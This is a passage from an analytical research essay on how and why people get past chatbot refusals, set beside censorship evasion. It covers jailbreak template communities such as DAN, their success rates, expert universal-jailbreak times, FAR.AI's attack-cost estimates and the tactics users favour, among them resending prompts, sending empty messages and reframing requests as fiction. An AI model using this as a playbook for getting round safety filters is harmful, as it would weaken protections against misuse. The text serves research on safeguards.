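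This sample excluded anyone who gave up after one or two masked messages, so it shows what persistent evaders do but not how many people become persistent. A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. Because many players are children, some of what looks like disguise may be spelling mistakes.

Of these platforms, Roblox is the most like a chatbot, because users get an immediate response and can try again within the same conversation. They improvised, using the filter's response to each message to decide what to type next, and did not need a vocabulary that a community had built up over years.

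### Being understood without being caught

The more someone alters a text, the less likely a filter is to catch it and the less likely other people are to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, use the term "Majority Understandable Modulation" for the point beyond which further alteration still helps a text escape detection but most readers can no longer follow it.

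Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who understand the text, and D(d) the chance that the filter flags it. The writer does best by choosing the d that makes

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

as large as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a light alteration 90% of readers understand a post and the filter has an 80% chance of catching it. The result is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A moderate alteration that 60% understand and the filter catches 30% of the time gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A heavy one that only 10% understand gives less than 0.1, however rarely the filter catches it. The writer should choose the moderate alteration.

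Fillies and colleagues model U(d) as an S-shaped curve that falls as d rises:

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here α sets how steeply understanding falls as alteration increases, and β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers no longer understand the text. Readers who share a background with the writer have a higher β, so a close community can use much heavier disguises than someone addressing the general public. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which works in 32 languages, has to reach people with little in common. Its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that on TikTok her team mainly uses symbols, numbers and asterisks. The team avoids euphemisms because they can be specific to one language, culture or group.

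To test the trade-off, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered them in seven ways, at five levels each, to produce 700 texts. Seven language models then judged whether each text contained misinformation, as a detector would, and tried to restore the original words, as a reader would. The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, depended heavily on the type of disguise.

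| Type of alteration | Altered words at which the model misses half the misinformation | Altered words at which it fails to restore half the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Spelling changed into another known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Sound-alike spellings, or spellings that form no known word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

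Code words escaped detection fastest, but the model could no longer recover the meaning long before it stopped flagging the texts. Sound-alike spellings stayed readable but mostly failed to hide anything. Only respelling a word as another known word let a text escape detection more often than not while the model could still usually restore it, and this worked only within a narrow range. These thresholds come from fitted curves, some of which matched the reading results poorly, so small differences between them mean little.

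No people took part, which matters most for the last column. The models had to restore the original words almost exactly, but a person can miss a word and still get the point of a sentence. The code words were also new to the models, while members of a real community would have learned theirs. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much disguise an insider can follow. It is a better guide to how well someone understands a code they have never seen before.

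### What carries over to chatbots

In a private conversation with a chatbot, the model is the only reader, so U(d) becomes the chance that the model understands the request. If the filter understands every request that the model does, and flags all the forbidden ones, then disguising the words cannot work. Disguise helps only when the model understands a request that the filter misses. This is likely when a company puts a word list or a small classifier in front of a much more capable model.

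Fillies and colleagues found that some disguises made models miss misinformation even though the models could largely restore the altered words. With emoji, models often flagged texts that they could not decipher. Disguising words should therefore work less well against a filter that reads meaning, but it will not become useless.

Chatbot users also don't need a shared vocabulary. Unlike a code word on Instagram, which is useless until other people know it, a phrasing that works on a model works for the first person who thinks of it. Users may still copy each other's successful wordings as jailbreak templates, but they do so to save effort, not to be understood.

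A filter that detects the meaning of a request still cannot determine why someone is making it. A novelist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a poison, and the model has only the user's word for which of them is asking. Chatbot users are therefore likely to put less effort into hiding the subject and more into changing the apparent purpose, for instance by presenting a request as fiction, art or research. Unlike misspelling, which leaves a trace in the text, this kind of evasion is hard to count because honest users explain themselves in the same way, and a false claim to be a nurse may be worded exactly like a true one.

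There is little direct evidence for this shift. For image generators, *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) describes disguised wording and artistic reframing as possible methods, but does not show which ordinary users prefer. There seem to be no comparable figures for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. They would make a good test because role-play already supplies a fictional frame, so users would have little need to disguise individual words.

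*The Garden of Forking Prompts* provides the closest evidence. It suggests that many story writers need neither method, because resending the same prompt often got them past a refusal, leaving little reason to learn a code. But most of their first jailbreak prompts came before any refusal, so these writers, like the Douyin creators, were acting on what they expected. A chatbot user can test a plain request in seconds, so false beliefs about the rules should fade faster than they do on Douyin, though they will last among people who never try one.

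Filters that analyze meaning also make mistakes. To find unsafe Roblox chat, Kaushik and colleagues gave language models stretches of 50 messages, which should help against splitting. The best of the four models caught 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. A chatbot company should do better because it can train a filter for its own rules. Still, the results show how a filter can miss people who disguise their purpose while blocking others who have nothing to hide.

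The older pattern persists wherever a chatbot still relies on a word list. In the five Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested, every question blocked on arrival contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English, which suggests that the filters weren't judging meaning. Four of the five services blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese, so that coinage, which once got around the lists, had evidently been added to them.

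Ablove and colleagues eventually got every blocked question past the filters by altering words. They tried variations systematically, with help from experts on Chinese censorship, so their result shows how weak the filters were but doesn't measure how many ordinary users get past them. Filters on the answer were harder to evade than filters on the question, because disguising the question doesn't stop the model from using the forbidden words in its answer.

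A model can still refuse a question that gets past the word list. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes political restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model that persist across languages and carry over to smaller models trained on its output. This suggests that the restrictions come from the model's training as well as from a filter. A new spelling may therefore get a question about Tiananmen past the filter, but the model can still recognise the subject and refuse. If so, altered spellings and coinages should be much more common in the logs of services with word lists than in those of other services, but they should often fail even on the services with word lists.

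## Who makes the workarounds, and does the contest escalate?

The students in Chen and Yang's experiment got past China's firewall with a tool somebody else had built. Most people who evade a state's blocks do the same. A few organisations write the software, rent the servers and repair the service each time a censor finds a way to block it, and everyone else downloads an app. How well evasion works therefore depends little on the typical user's skill and much more on whether the suppliers can keep up with the censor.

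For *Bridging Barriers* (2024), Xue, Ablove and colleagues interviewed 19 people at 12 of these organisations, including Psiphon, GreatFire and Proton VPN. Together, the 12 serve more than 100 million people a month. The researchers also questioned 24 users, 16 from Russia and eight from China. Many were recruited through university mailing lists, so the group was younger and better educated than most. Even so, seven who had tried tools they had to set up themselves found it difficult. The 13 who reported little or no trouble mostly used tools that work at the press of a button.

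### Repairing a blocked tool

Censors had blocked every provider in the study at some point. Six providers described much the same response, in which engineers notice that connections are failing, work out how the censor recognises the tool's traffic, and change the software so that the traffic looks different. Four prepare for blocking by building several connection methods into their tools, so that they can switch when one fails. Another prepares by moving its traffic around more than 3,000 servers, but it still lost many users in 2021, when censors found its servers faster than it could replace them.

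Finding out what went wrong can be harder than fixing it. Some providers collect no data on how people use their tools, because a government might get hold of it. They rely on user complaints, which one developer described as vague, confused and impossible to reproduce. Seven providers said the lack of feedback made repairs harder. One provider deliberately keeps its error messages uninformative because a censor probing the server could learn from them, so its users can't tell a block from a cancelled account.

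Users rarely wait for a broken tool to be fixed. Eleven of the 24 users switch tools whenever one stops working, and only one had contacted a provider for help. One provider spent a month developing a fix, but users would not come back because they assumed the tool had stopped working for good.

Users and providers agree that censors concentrate on the most popular tools. One provider that serves China believes the censors could shut down every tool but deliberately leave a gap. If that is right, a tool may survive because the censor tolerates it rather than because of its makers' skill.

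### Money and trust

Every new user adds to a provider's costs. A free tool can gain thousands to millions of users in a day, while the agencies that fund these tools are slow to react. Two providers described slowing everyone's connection during recent surges so that more people could get through. Providers also compete for the same grants, which makes them less inclined to share what they know.

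Trust matters because a user's traffic passes through the provider's machines. A dishonest provider could record it, sell it or hand it to the police, and five of the users feared that some tools were government traps. Providers try to reassure people by publishing their code or paying for outside audits, and one works under real names. But many users will use any tool that connects. One user who did not trust the tool at all still read banned sites with it, but would post something sensitive only from abroad.

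Fear of the authorities has more effect on how tools spread. Nineteen of the 24 users said people find tools by word of mouth. Several participants thought distributing a tool was riskier than using one, so users share access only with people they know well.

### Jailbreak templates in 2023

A jailbreak template is much easier to supply than a VPN. It is only text, so its author doesn't have to rent a server or apply for a grant, and can test it within seconds. Users also don't have to send their private traffic through a stranger's machine. Far more people should therefore be able to supply templates. But the company that runs the chatbot can read the same public forums as its users and change the model for everyone at once.

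In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched Reddit, the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the labels users had given their posts.

These templates came from 803 accounts. The 632 accounts that shared only one each supplied 45% of the total, so amateurs contributed many of them. A core of 28 accounts kept revising and sharing templates for more than 100 days, averaging about nine each. The most active posted 36 across three Discord servers.

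Most members of the forums seem to have posted no jailbreaks. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the researchers collected jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there. They may have missed some posted in unusual formats. Still, most people apparently used jailbreaks that others had made, as they do with VPNs.

Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of templates and grouped similar ones into 131 families. They call these families "communities", but the people who shared the templates need not have known each other. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine templates, and an average of two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days. The larger families involved an average of 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. People seem to have copied and reworked the templates that succeeded and soon dropped the rest.

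Templates usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, all of them from FlowGPT, because the other two sites had no new ones after June. The shift may therefore reflect the growth of one site more than a general change in where people share jailbreaks.

One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. People on Discord had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. A template should last longer when fewer people use it. Suppose each use has a small chance, q, of alerting the company. On average, people will get 1/q uses out of the template before the company notices, however many of them share it. If q is one in 10,000, then 20 people who each use it ten times a day will have about 50 days, while 10,000 people using it that often will have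 less than three hours. These figures are invented. The same reasoning applies to a VPN that becomes too popular.

### What happened to the old templates

In 2023, noticing a template did not mean stopping it. Shen and colleagues tested 55 templates from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. They asked 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, from malware to political lobbying, and counted how often the model answered.

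| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answers without a template | Answers with a template, on average | Answers with the best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | nearly 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

By November, someone who pasted in an old template was less likely to get an answer than someone who asked directly. With many of the templates attached, the model even refused to add one and one. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the templates. Small changes to the wording got around it, raising the best template's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Copying a template mostly failed, but people who could adapt one still had a good chance of getting an answer.

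The most widely spread family was built around "DAN" ("do anything now"), the best-known early jailbreak. It stopped spreading after October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated fixes may have ended it. But they last saw a new version on 11 October, nearly four weeks before OpenAI released the model that blocked most templates. Several related families were still spreading, so people may have moved on to newer texts instead.

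The public forums outlasted these templates. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Reddit acted under its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site, according to RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*. At about the same time, the social network X was changing its terms to make jailbreaking punishable.

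Nobody seems to have published a count of where the forum's members went. The ban probably affected people who came to copy templates more than those who wrote them, because skilled users had been sharing their work in private Discord servers since 2023. The ban may also have made new templates harder for companies to find.

### Do ordinary attempts get more elaborate?

In an arms race between users and companies, attempts should become more elaborate as defences improve. Templates grew longer during 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updated models, and on average they were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. But Shen and colleagues found no clear relation between a template's length and its success, so users may have added some of the extra text in the mistaken belief that it helped.

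Posted templates are also only a small part of what people type. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. These included general chatbot logs and material from participants at two DEF CON hacker conferences. From a sample of 103,981 conversations, they calculated 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and how far a computer could compress the text. They then compared successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and ordinary conversations using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

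δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X and Y are the scores of two texts picked at random, one from each group. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means every text in one group scores higher than every text in the other. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. Ignoring ties, this means a text from one group would score higher than a text from the other about 51% of the time.

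Differences in opposite directions cancel out in that average, so the individual results are more informative. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, delta was within 0.15 of zero, which Creo and colleagues treat as negligible. The largest difference, 0.20, was in length; successful jailbreaks tended to be longer than ordinary conversations.

Creo and colleagues looked for changes over time in WildChat, the only collection whose dates cover a long enough period. Users' messages stayed about as complex and as toxic as before. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to updates to OpenAI's models. They conclude that ordinary users have reached a ceiling and that an endless arms race is unlikely.

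The way they identified jailbreaks makes this conclusion much less secure. An automatic detector scored each side of a conversation for toxicity. If both sides scored above a threshold, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak, and if only the user did, it counted as a failed one. This method could count someone who swears at a chatbot as a jailbreaker, and it would miss someone who politely obtains instructions for making a poison. The complexity of a text is also a poor measure of ingenuity, because a short phrase may have taken someone weeks to find.

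Creo and colleagues also found no power law, a pattern in which a few attempts would be enormously more complex than the rest. But that doesn't establish a ceiling on complexity either, since other common distributions have no upper limit. The newest logs are from 2024, before companies introduced many of today's strongest safeguards.

The study suggests that people who were openly abusive or explicit with chatbots in 2023 and 2024 did not turn to more elaborate language when the models improved. It reveals little about the rare skilled user. Creo and colleagues warn that researchers might develop more sophisticated methods, which ordinary users could copy.

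### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how long its specialists took to find a universal jailbreak that would get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier model, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later one took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new method.

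The institute, a government body, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did to find one. The test measured only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use the answers.

The same model can be well protected on one subject and poorly protected on others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute found a similar pattern. It also found that more capable models were barely harder to attack, and concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Easy jailbreaks may therefore persist on many subjects because the company has chosen to focus its effort elsewhere, as the provider in China suspected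 the censors there had done.

Experts also took hours to defeat the safeguards against cyberattacks in 2026. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. It found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some of them within hours. Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's safety documentation, writes that OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute had reported, but that the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. These times can't be combined with the earlier results to show a trend, because the subjects differ and the testers gain experience too.

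OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so that old methods don't start working again.

A model with a high refusal rate can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and separate filters and checks on suspicious accounts would stop some of them. Still, repeated attempts help explain how experts can get past a model that refuses most individual attacks. AI models can now search for bypasses themselves, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for GPT-5.6, according to Forkast.

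### Copying and inventing

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports a test of how far attackers can get with known methods. The researchers broke existing jailbreaks into their basic parts, some of which came from public forums and code repositories. Software then recombined the parts into several hundred thousand prompts and tried them on four leading models. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

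Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 cost $58 if it had to work in every area, and $24 if it only had to work for cyberattacks. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

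New combinations of known methods failed on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute's experts had bypassed GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours during testing. OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks in between, so the two teams faced slightly different systems. But both results would make sense if the best safeguards now stop most copied methods and still fail against new ones.

Ordinary users and experts therefore face different contests, at least on the best-protected models. Someone who wants an explicit story usually faces safeguards that a company has spent less on, and can often get one by resending the prompt or switching to another chatbot, so neither side has much reason to escalate. On weapons and cyberattacks, the companies and a small number of experts respond to each other's moves, and the experts now have to do more work than before.

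The two contests affect each other when an expert publishes a method that others can use. In the earlier rule, a template cuts the effort, E, to almost nothing for everyone who copies it, while their chance of success, p, may be nearly as high as the expert's. How much they gain depends on whether the method spreads faster than the company can block it. In 2023, templates took an average of 23 days to reach websites, and many still worked months later. There seem to be no comparable figures for 2026. With an openly downloadable model, the company cannot fix the copies people already have, so a published method keeps working for as long as they use them.

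## Who jailbreaks chatbots, and what do they ask for?

Most people who try to get past a refusal are ordinary users who didn't get what they asked for, not security experts or writers of jailbreak templates. To estimate how many such users there are, Grosse and Ebert surveyed British adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Of the 3,270 people they screened, who closely matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. They then analysed the answers of 906 of these regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

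Many people who jailbreak a chatbot would not call it that, so Grosse and Ebert avoided the word. They asked people whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task, and asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had refused at first. Of the 834 people whose answers the paper reports, 351 had met a refusal. Of these, 107 had never tried to get past one, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times. The published figures do not account for the other 13. In all, 231 people had tried, which is 28% of the 834 and 66% of those who had met a refusal.

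### Why two in three is so high

In Roberts's survey of urban China, only about one in six of the people who knew of ways around the firewall had ever used one. In the British survey, 28% of regular chatbot users had tried to get past a refusal. The gap in percentage points is smaller if both surveys count everyone. Regular users made up 36% of the British sample, so about 10% of all British adults had tried, assuming that people who use chatbots less often have never tried. In urban China, 5% of everyone surveyed had used a way around the firewall.

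The rest of the gap probably has several causes. Everyone who has met a refusal has asked for something, whereas many people who know about the firewall want nothing behind it. In terms of the earlier rule, V is above zero for everyone in the British group, and E is close to zero because rewording a request is so easy.

Grosse and Ebert also define jailbreaking broadly, as any attempt to overcome a built-in limit, so they count a user who politely explains what they meant. One participant, who was correcting an over-refusal, wrote that the chatbot had misinterpreted a request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". In other cases, the chatbot may have been unable to answer, with no rule involved. When asked how they had noticed the refusal, 199 people said the chatbot showed its policy, but 159 said it kept failing to provide the information and 47 mentioned an error message.

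Two in three is also the share of people who have tried to get past a refusal at least once, not the share of refusals that people try to get past. If users tried to get past one refusal in five, at random, someone who had met five refusals would have a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance of having tried at least once. Users could therefore accept most refusals even though most users have resisted at least one.

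The survey also misses some people, because only those who had met a refusal answered the question about getting past one. Some story writers, for example, may have always started with a jailbreak that worked and so never met a refusal.

### Fun, curiosity and information

The 231 people gave three main reasons in almost equal numbers. They wanted to explore what the chatbot could do or where its limits lay (129 people), have fun (121) or get the information (120). These add up to more than 231 because 65 people gave two of the reasons and 38 gave all three. One other participant was writing a book with a chatbot that would not describe a gory scene.

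So only about half of them were even partly after the refused information. This complicates the prediction that good substitutes reduce evasion, because a rival chatbot that answers straight away is no substitute for someone who wants to see whether they can get past a refusal. Grosse and Ebert suggest that much of what they measured is better described as exploring a new technology. If they are right, some of this behavior should fade as chatbots become familiar, though no later survey seems to have repeated the question.

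Among the regular users, men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, compared with 60 of 380 women). The published figures do not show whether women met fewer refusals or were more willing to accept them. People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried it. But when Grosse and Ebert put such traits into a single statistical model, none reliably predicted who had tried. Jailbreaking seems to be more evenly spread than VPN use in China, as one would expect of something that needs no special tool.

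### What happens straight after a refusal

People's memories of their own behaviour are unreliable, and logs of real conversations give different results. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large public collections of logs to measure whether a refusal makes people stop. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does, so simply comparing conversations in which the model refused with those in which it answered is misleading. Users of one model, Koala-13B, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests.

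When many people send nearly the same request, a model refuses some and answers others almost at random. Kireyev matched such requests and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

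The effect of a refusal depended on the users as well as the model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would continue by 7.6 points in an ordinary sample of conversations, but by only 2.9 points in a sample with additional risky requests. People who often ask for forbidden things may be less likely to stop after a refusal.

In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, users even seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that refusals had no effect. After a refusal, 41% of users' messages were empty. Of the rest, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Sending an empty message made the model produce a new answer, which often contained what it had just refused to write. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, most of the apparent increase disappeared, which suggests that it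 came from a group of people who kept retrying.

Some of the people who appear to leave in Kireyev's data were probably trying again in a new conversation, so Kireyev's results do not necessarily conflict with the survey. Kireyev could see only whether the user continued the same conversation. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* followed story prompts across conversations, and 94% of the prompts that revised an earlier one came in a different conversation from the earlier version. The paper also reports that resending a refused prompt worked more often in a new conversation. Among people who had tried both, a resend got past the refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one.

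### Sexual requests in the logs

The survey did not ask which subjects people had been refused on, so the best evidence comes from chat logs, most of it old. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. An OpenAI moderation tool flagged 6% of the users' messages, and 88.51% of the flagged messages were sexual. An appendix gives a slightly different breakdown, but sexual content dominates there too.

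*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 on a website where people could try 25 models. The same tool flagged 54,427 of the conversations, of which 33,968 (62%) contained sexual content. Harassment was the next most common category, with 21,167. A conversation could fall into more than one category.

The two percentages differ partly because one counts messages and the other counts conversations. Suppose ten people each send 100 messages in a sexual role-play and 90 people each ask a single abusive question. Sexual content would make up 92% of the messages but involve only 10% of the people. Role-play takes many messages, so counting messages overstates how many people want it.

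A message could also be flagged without being refused. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's models often went along with sexual requests, and in April and May the tools flagged a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of the users'. The figures therefore describe what people asked for, whether or not they had to get around a refusal.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* comes closer to counting refusals, using a later and larger version of WildChat. Of its 275,635 story prompts, 43.5% were explicit, a label that covers sexual content, fetishes and humour about the body. The refusal rates given earlier, 23% for explicit prompts and 1.9% for the rest, imply roughly 27,600 refusals of explicit prompts and 3,000 of others, so about nine in ten refused story prompts were explicit.

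People also kept working on explicit stories for longer. Among users who wrote both kinds, explicit stories went through 1.8 times as many versions as other stories. The ratio was still 1.5 among stories that the models never refused, so refusals alone don't explain why sexual requests make up so much of the logs.

### A few people with many uses

Zhao and colleagues also searched WildChat for jailbreak templates that users had copied from the internet. For the seven most common, they reported how many times each appeared and how many people used it. They counted a use as successful if a moderation tool flagged the chatbot's reply. The table adds the average number of uses per person.

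| Template | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Successful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

The template with the most users was Do Anything Now (DAN), which was not tied to one subject. Narotica, a template for explicit stories, had fewer than half as many users but the most uses, with about four times as many uses per user as DAN. The three templates with openly erotic names account for most of the uses in the table (66%) but less than half of the users (46%, if people who used two templates are counted twice).

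DAN's low success rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI's updates may have defeated it more often than the others. But the tools could detect success only when the reply was sexual, abusive or violent, so if someone used DAN to get a political opinion or malicious code, a full answer would probably have counted as a failure.

Copied templates were also rare. Even if each of the 9,845 uses came from a separate conversation, they would make up less than 1% of WildChat's conversations, and their users accounted for less than 1% of its internet addresses. Zhao and colleagues counted only seven templates, so the true share was higher, but probably far below the 28% of British regular users who had tried to get past a refusal. Most people who try seem to use their own words or just ask again, which fits the prediction that most attempts take very little effort.

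Internet addresses are only a rough guide to the number of people, because one person can have several addresses and several people can share one. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* tried to correct for this by merging addresses that had sent nearly identical story prompts. It then grouped the successive versions of each story, which produced 24,291 groups. The typical user had one group, but a single user had 5,560, or 23% of the total. That user may have been one extremely persistent person, or many people who had copied the same template and were merged by the method.

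### What the logs leave out

OpenAI's moderation tool sorted the messages it flagged into five categories: sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. It had no category for politics, hacking or help with making weapons. Zhao and colleagues' other tool, Detoxify, has the same gap because it detects insults, threats, obscenity and similar language. The 88.51% figure therefore means that sexual messages greatly outnumbered hateful, violent and abusive ones. Comparing them with political or dangerous requests would require other evidence.

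The tools also missed much of the toxic content. In WildChat, at least one of them flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool had missed many that the other caught. Zheng and colleagues also found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's tool had not flagged. Sexual content may be easier to detect because it uses recognisable words. If so, it makes up a larger share of flagged messages than of harmful ones.

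The people in these logs are also unusual. WildChat ran on a website used mainly by programmers, and people shared links to it on Reddit. Users did not need an account, which Zhao and colleagues say may have attracted those who wanted to discuss things they would avoid under their own names. Someone who wanted explicit stories had a good reason to prefer WildChat to an ordinary ChatGPT account. WildChat also announced that it would publish the conversations, which gave anyone planning a serious crime a good reason to stay away. Both effects would raise the share of sexual requests.

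The people who most want refused material may also have moved to a model that provides it. This could happen on Zheng and colleagues' website, where visitors could choose which model to talk to. Visitors had about 30,000 conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, which refused a great deal, and about as many with Vicuna-33B, which had no comparable safety training. The moderation tool flagged users' messages in 831 of the Llama conversations and 7,083 of the Vicuna conversations. Among those flagged conversations, it also flagged the model's replies in 53 with Llama and 6,721 with Vicuna. People looking for forbidden material had apparently learned that Vicuna would provide it. However, the counts include duplicate conversations, so a few heavy users or automated scripts may account for much of the difference.

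Someone who saw only Llama's logs would conclude that few people wanted such material. A strict model may receive few forbidden requests because it has led people to think these requests are wrong, or because people make them elsewhere.

The companies could answer many of these questions, since they can see each refusal and what the user did next, but they seem to have published no breakdown of refused requests by subject for 2025 or 2026. The closest public figures come from academic collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, and most of those conversations were with models the companies have since replaced.

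### What companion users complain about

More recent evidence comes from *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Character.AI, where people create companion chatbot characters and share them with other users. The researchers read 2,468 descriptions that users had written for their characters. The descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user for 63% of the most popular characters and 51% of a random sample. "Intimate" covered anything from a marriage to a secret crush, so these figures do not show how many people wanted explicit scenes. The descriptions also show only what their writers hoped the chatbots would say.

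Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, written up to late 2024, about using the service. Some users complained that characters turned sexual without encouragement, even in stories about families, and a few found this distressing. But complaints about too little sexual content were "far more common". Users described filters that cut off replies halfway or blocked a kiss or a cuddle. Some asked how to get past the filters, and others shared advice or showed off their results.

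The researchers were looking for themes and did not publish a count of the complaints, so the size of the difference is unknown. People content with a filter also have little reason to write about it. Character.AI had many users under 18 at the time, and announced in October 2025 that it would bar them. Adults may think blocking a love scene is unjustified, but few people would object to a filter that keeps sexual role-play away from children. The posts rarely show whether the person complaining was an adult or a child.

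*Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Fabes had three language models sort 5,504 Reddit posts from companion chatbot communities. In 970 posts, the main subject was the writer's relationship with their own chatbot. Among those, 452 were mainly about companionship, 445 about romance and only 73 (8%) about sex.

Fabes gives several reasons why people might discuss sex less than they engage in it. Some of the communities restrict explicit posts, and people may be embarrassed to discuss it with strangers. Each post also received only one main topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned sexual role-play counted as companionship. Fabes's search terms, such as "soulmate" and "attached", also bias the sample away from sex because they are unlikely to turn up many complaints about filters.

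The two studies also measure different things, because a post about limits on sexual content isn't necessarily about sex. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) sorted 3,292 Reddit posts about romance with AI. They found that 6% described a loving relationship with a chatbot, while 26% concerned the platforms' rules and their enforcement. The second group included complaints about censorship and limits on sexual role-play, along with posts about changed models, closed accounts and age checks. An angry post about a filter that interrupts love scenes would belong in that group, but in Fabes's study it would probably count as a technical matter, the category that included company policy.

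## Do political refusals draw more effort than dangerous ones?

The moderation tools that sorted the public chatbot logs had no category for politics or weapons, so researchers can't use the logs to compare how hard people try to get each kind of content. The other evidence comes mostly from journalists' tests and companies' reports on misuse. It is easy to misread because "effort" can mean several things, including total attempts and attempts per person. Ten thousand people who each try once to get a rude poem about a president make as many attempts in total as ten people who each try a thousand times to get help with malware.

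It helps to keep four measures apart: how many people try, how many attempts each person makes, how much skill they have, and how much harm follows if an attempt succeeds. Together they give a rough figure for the expected harm:

expected harm = N × a × p × h

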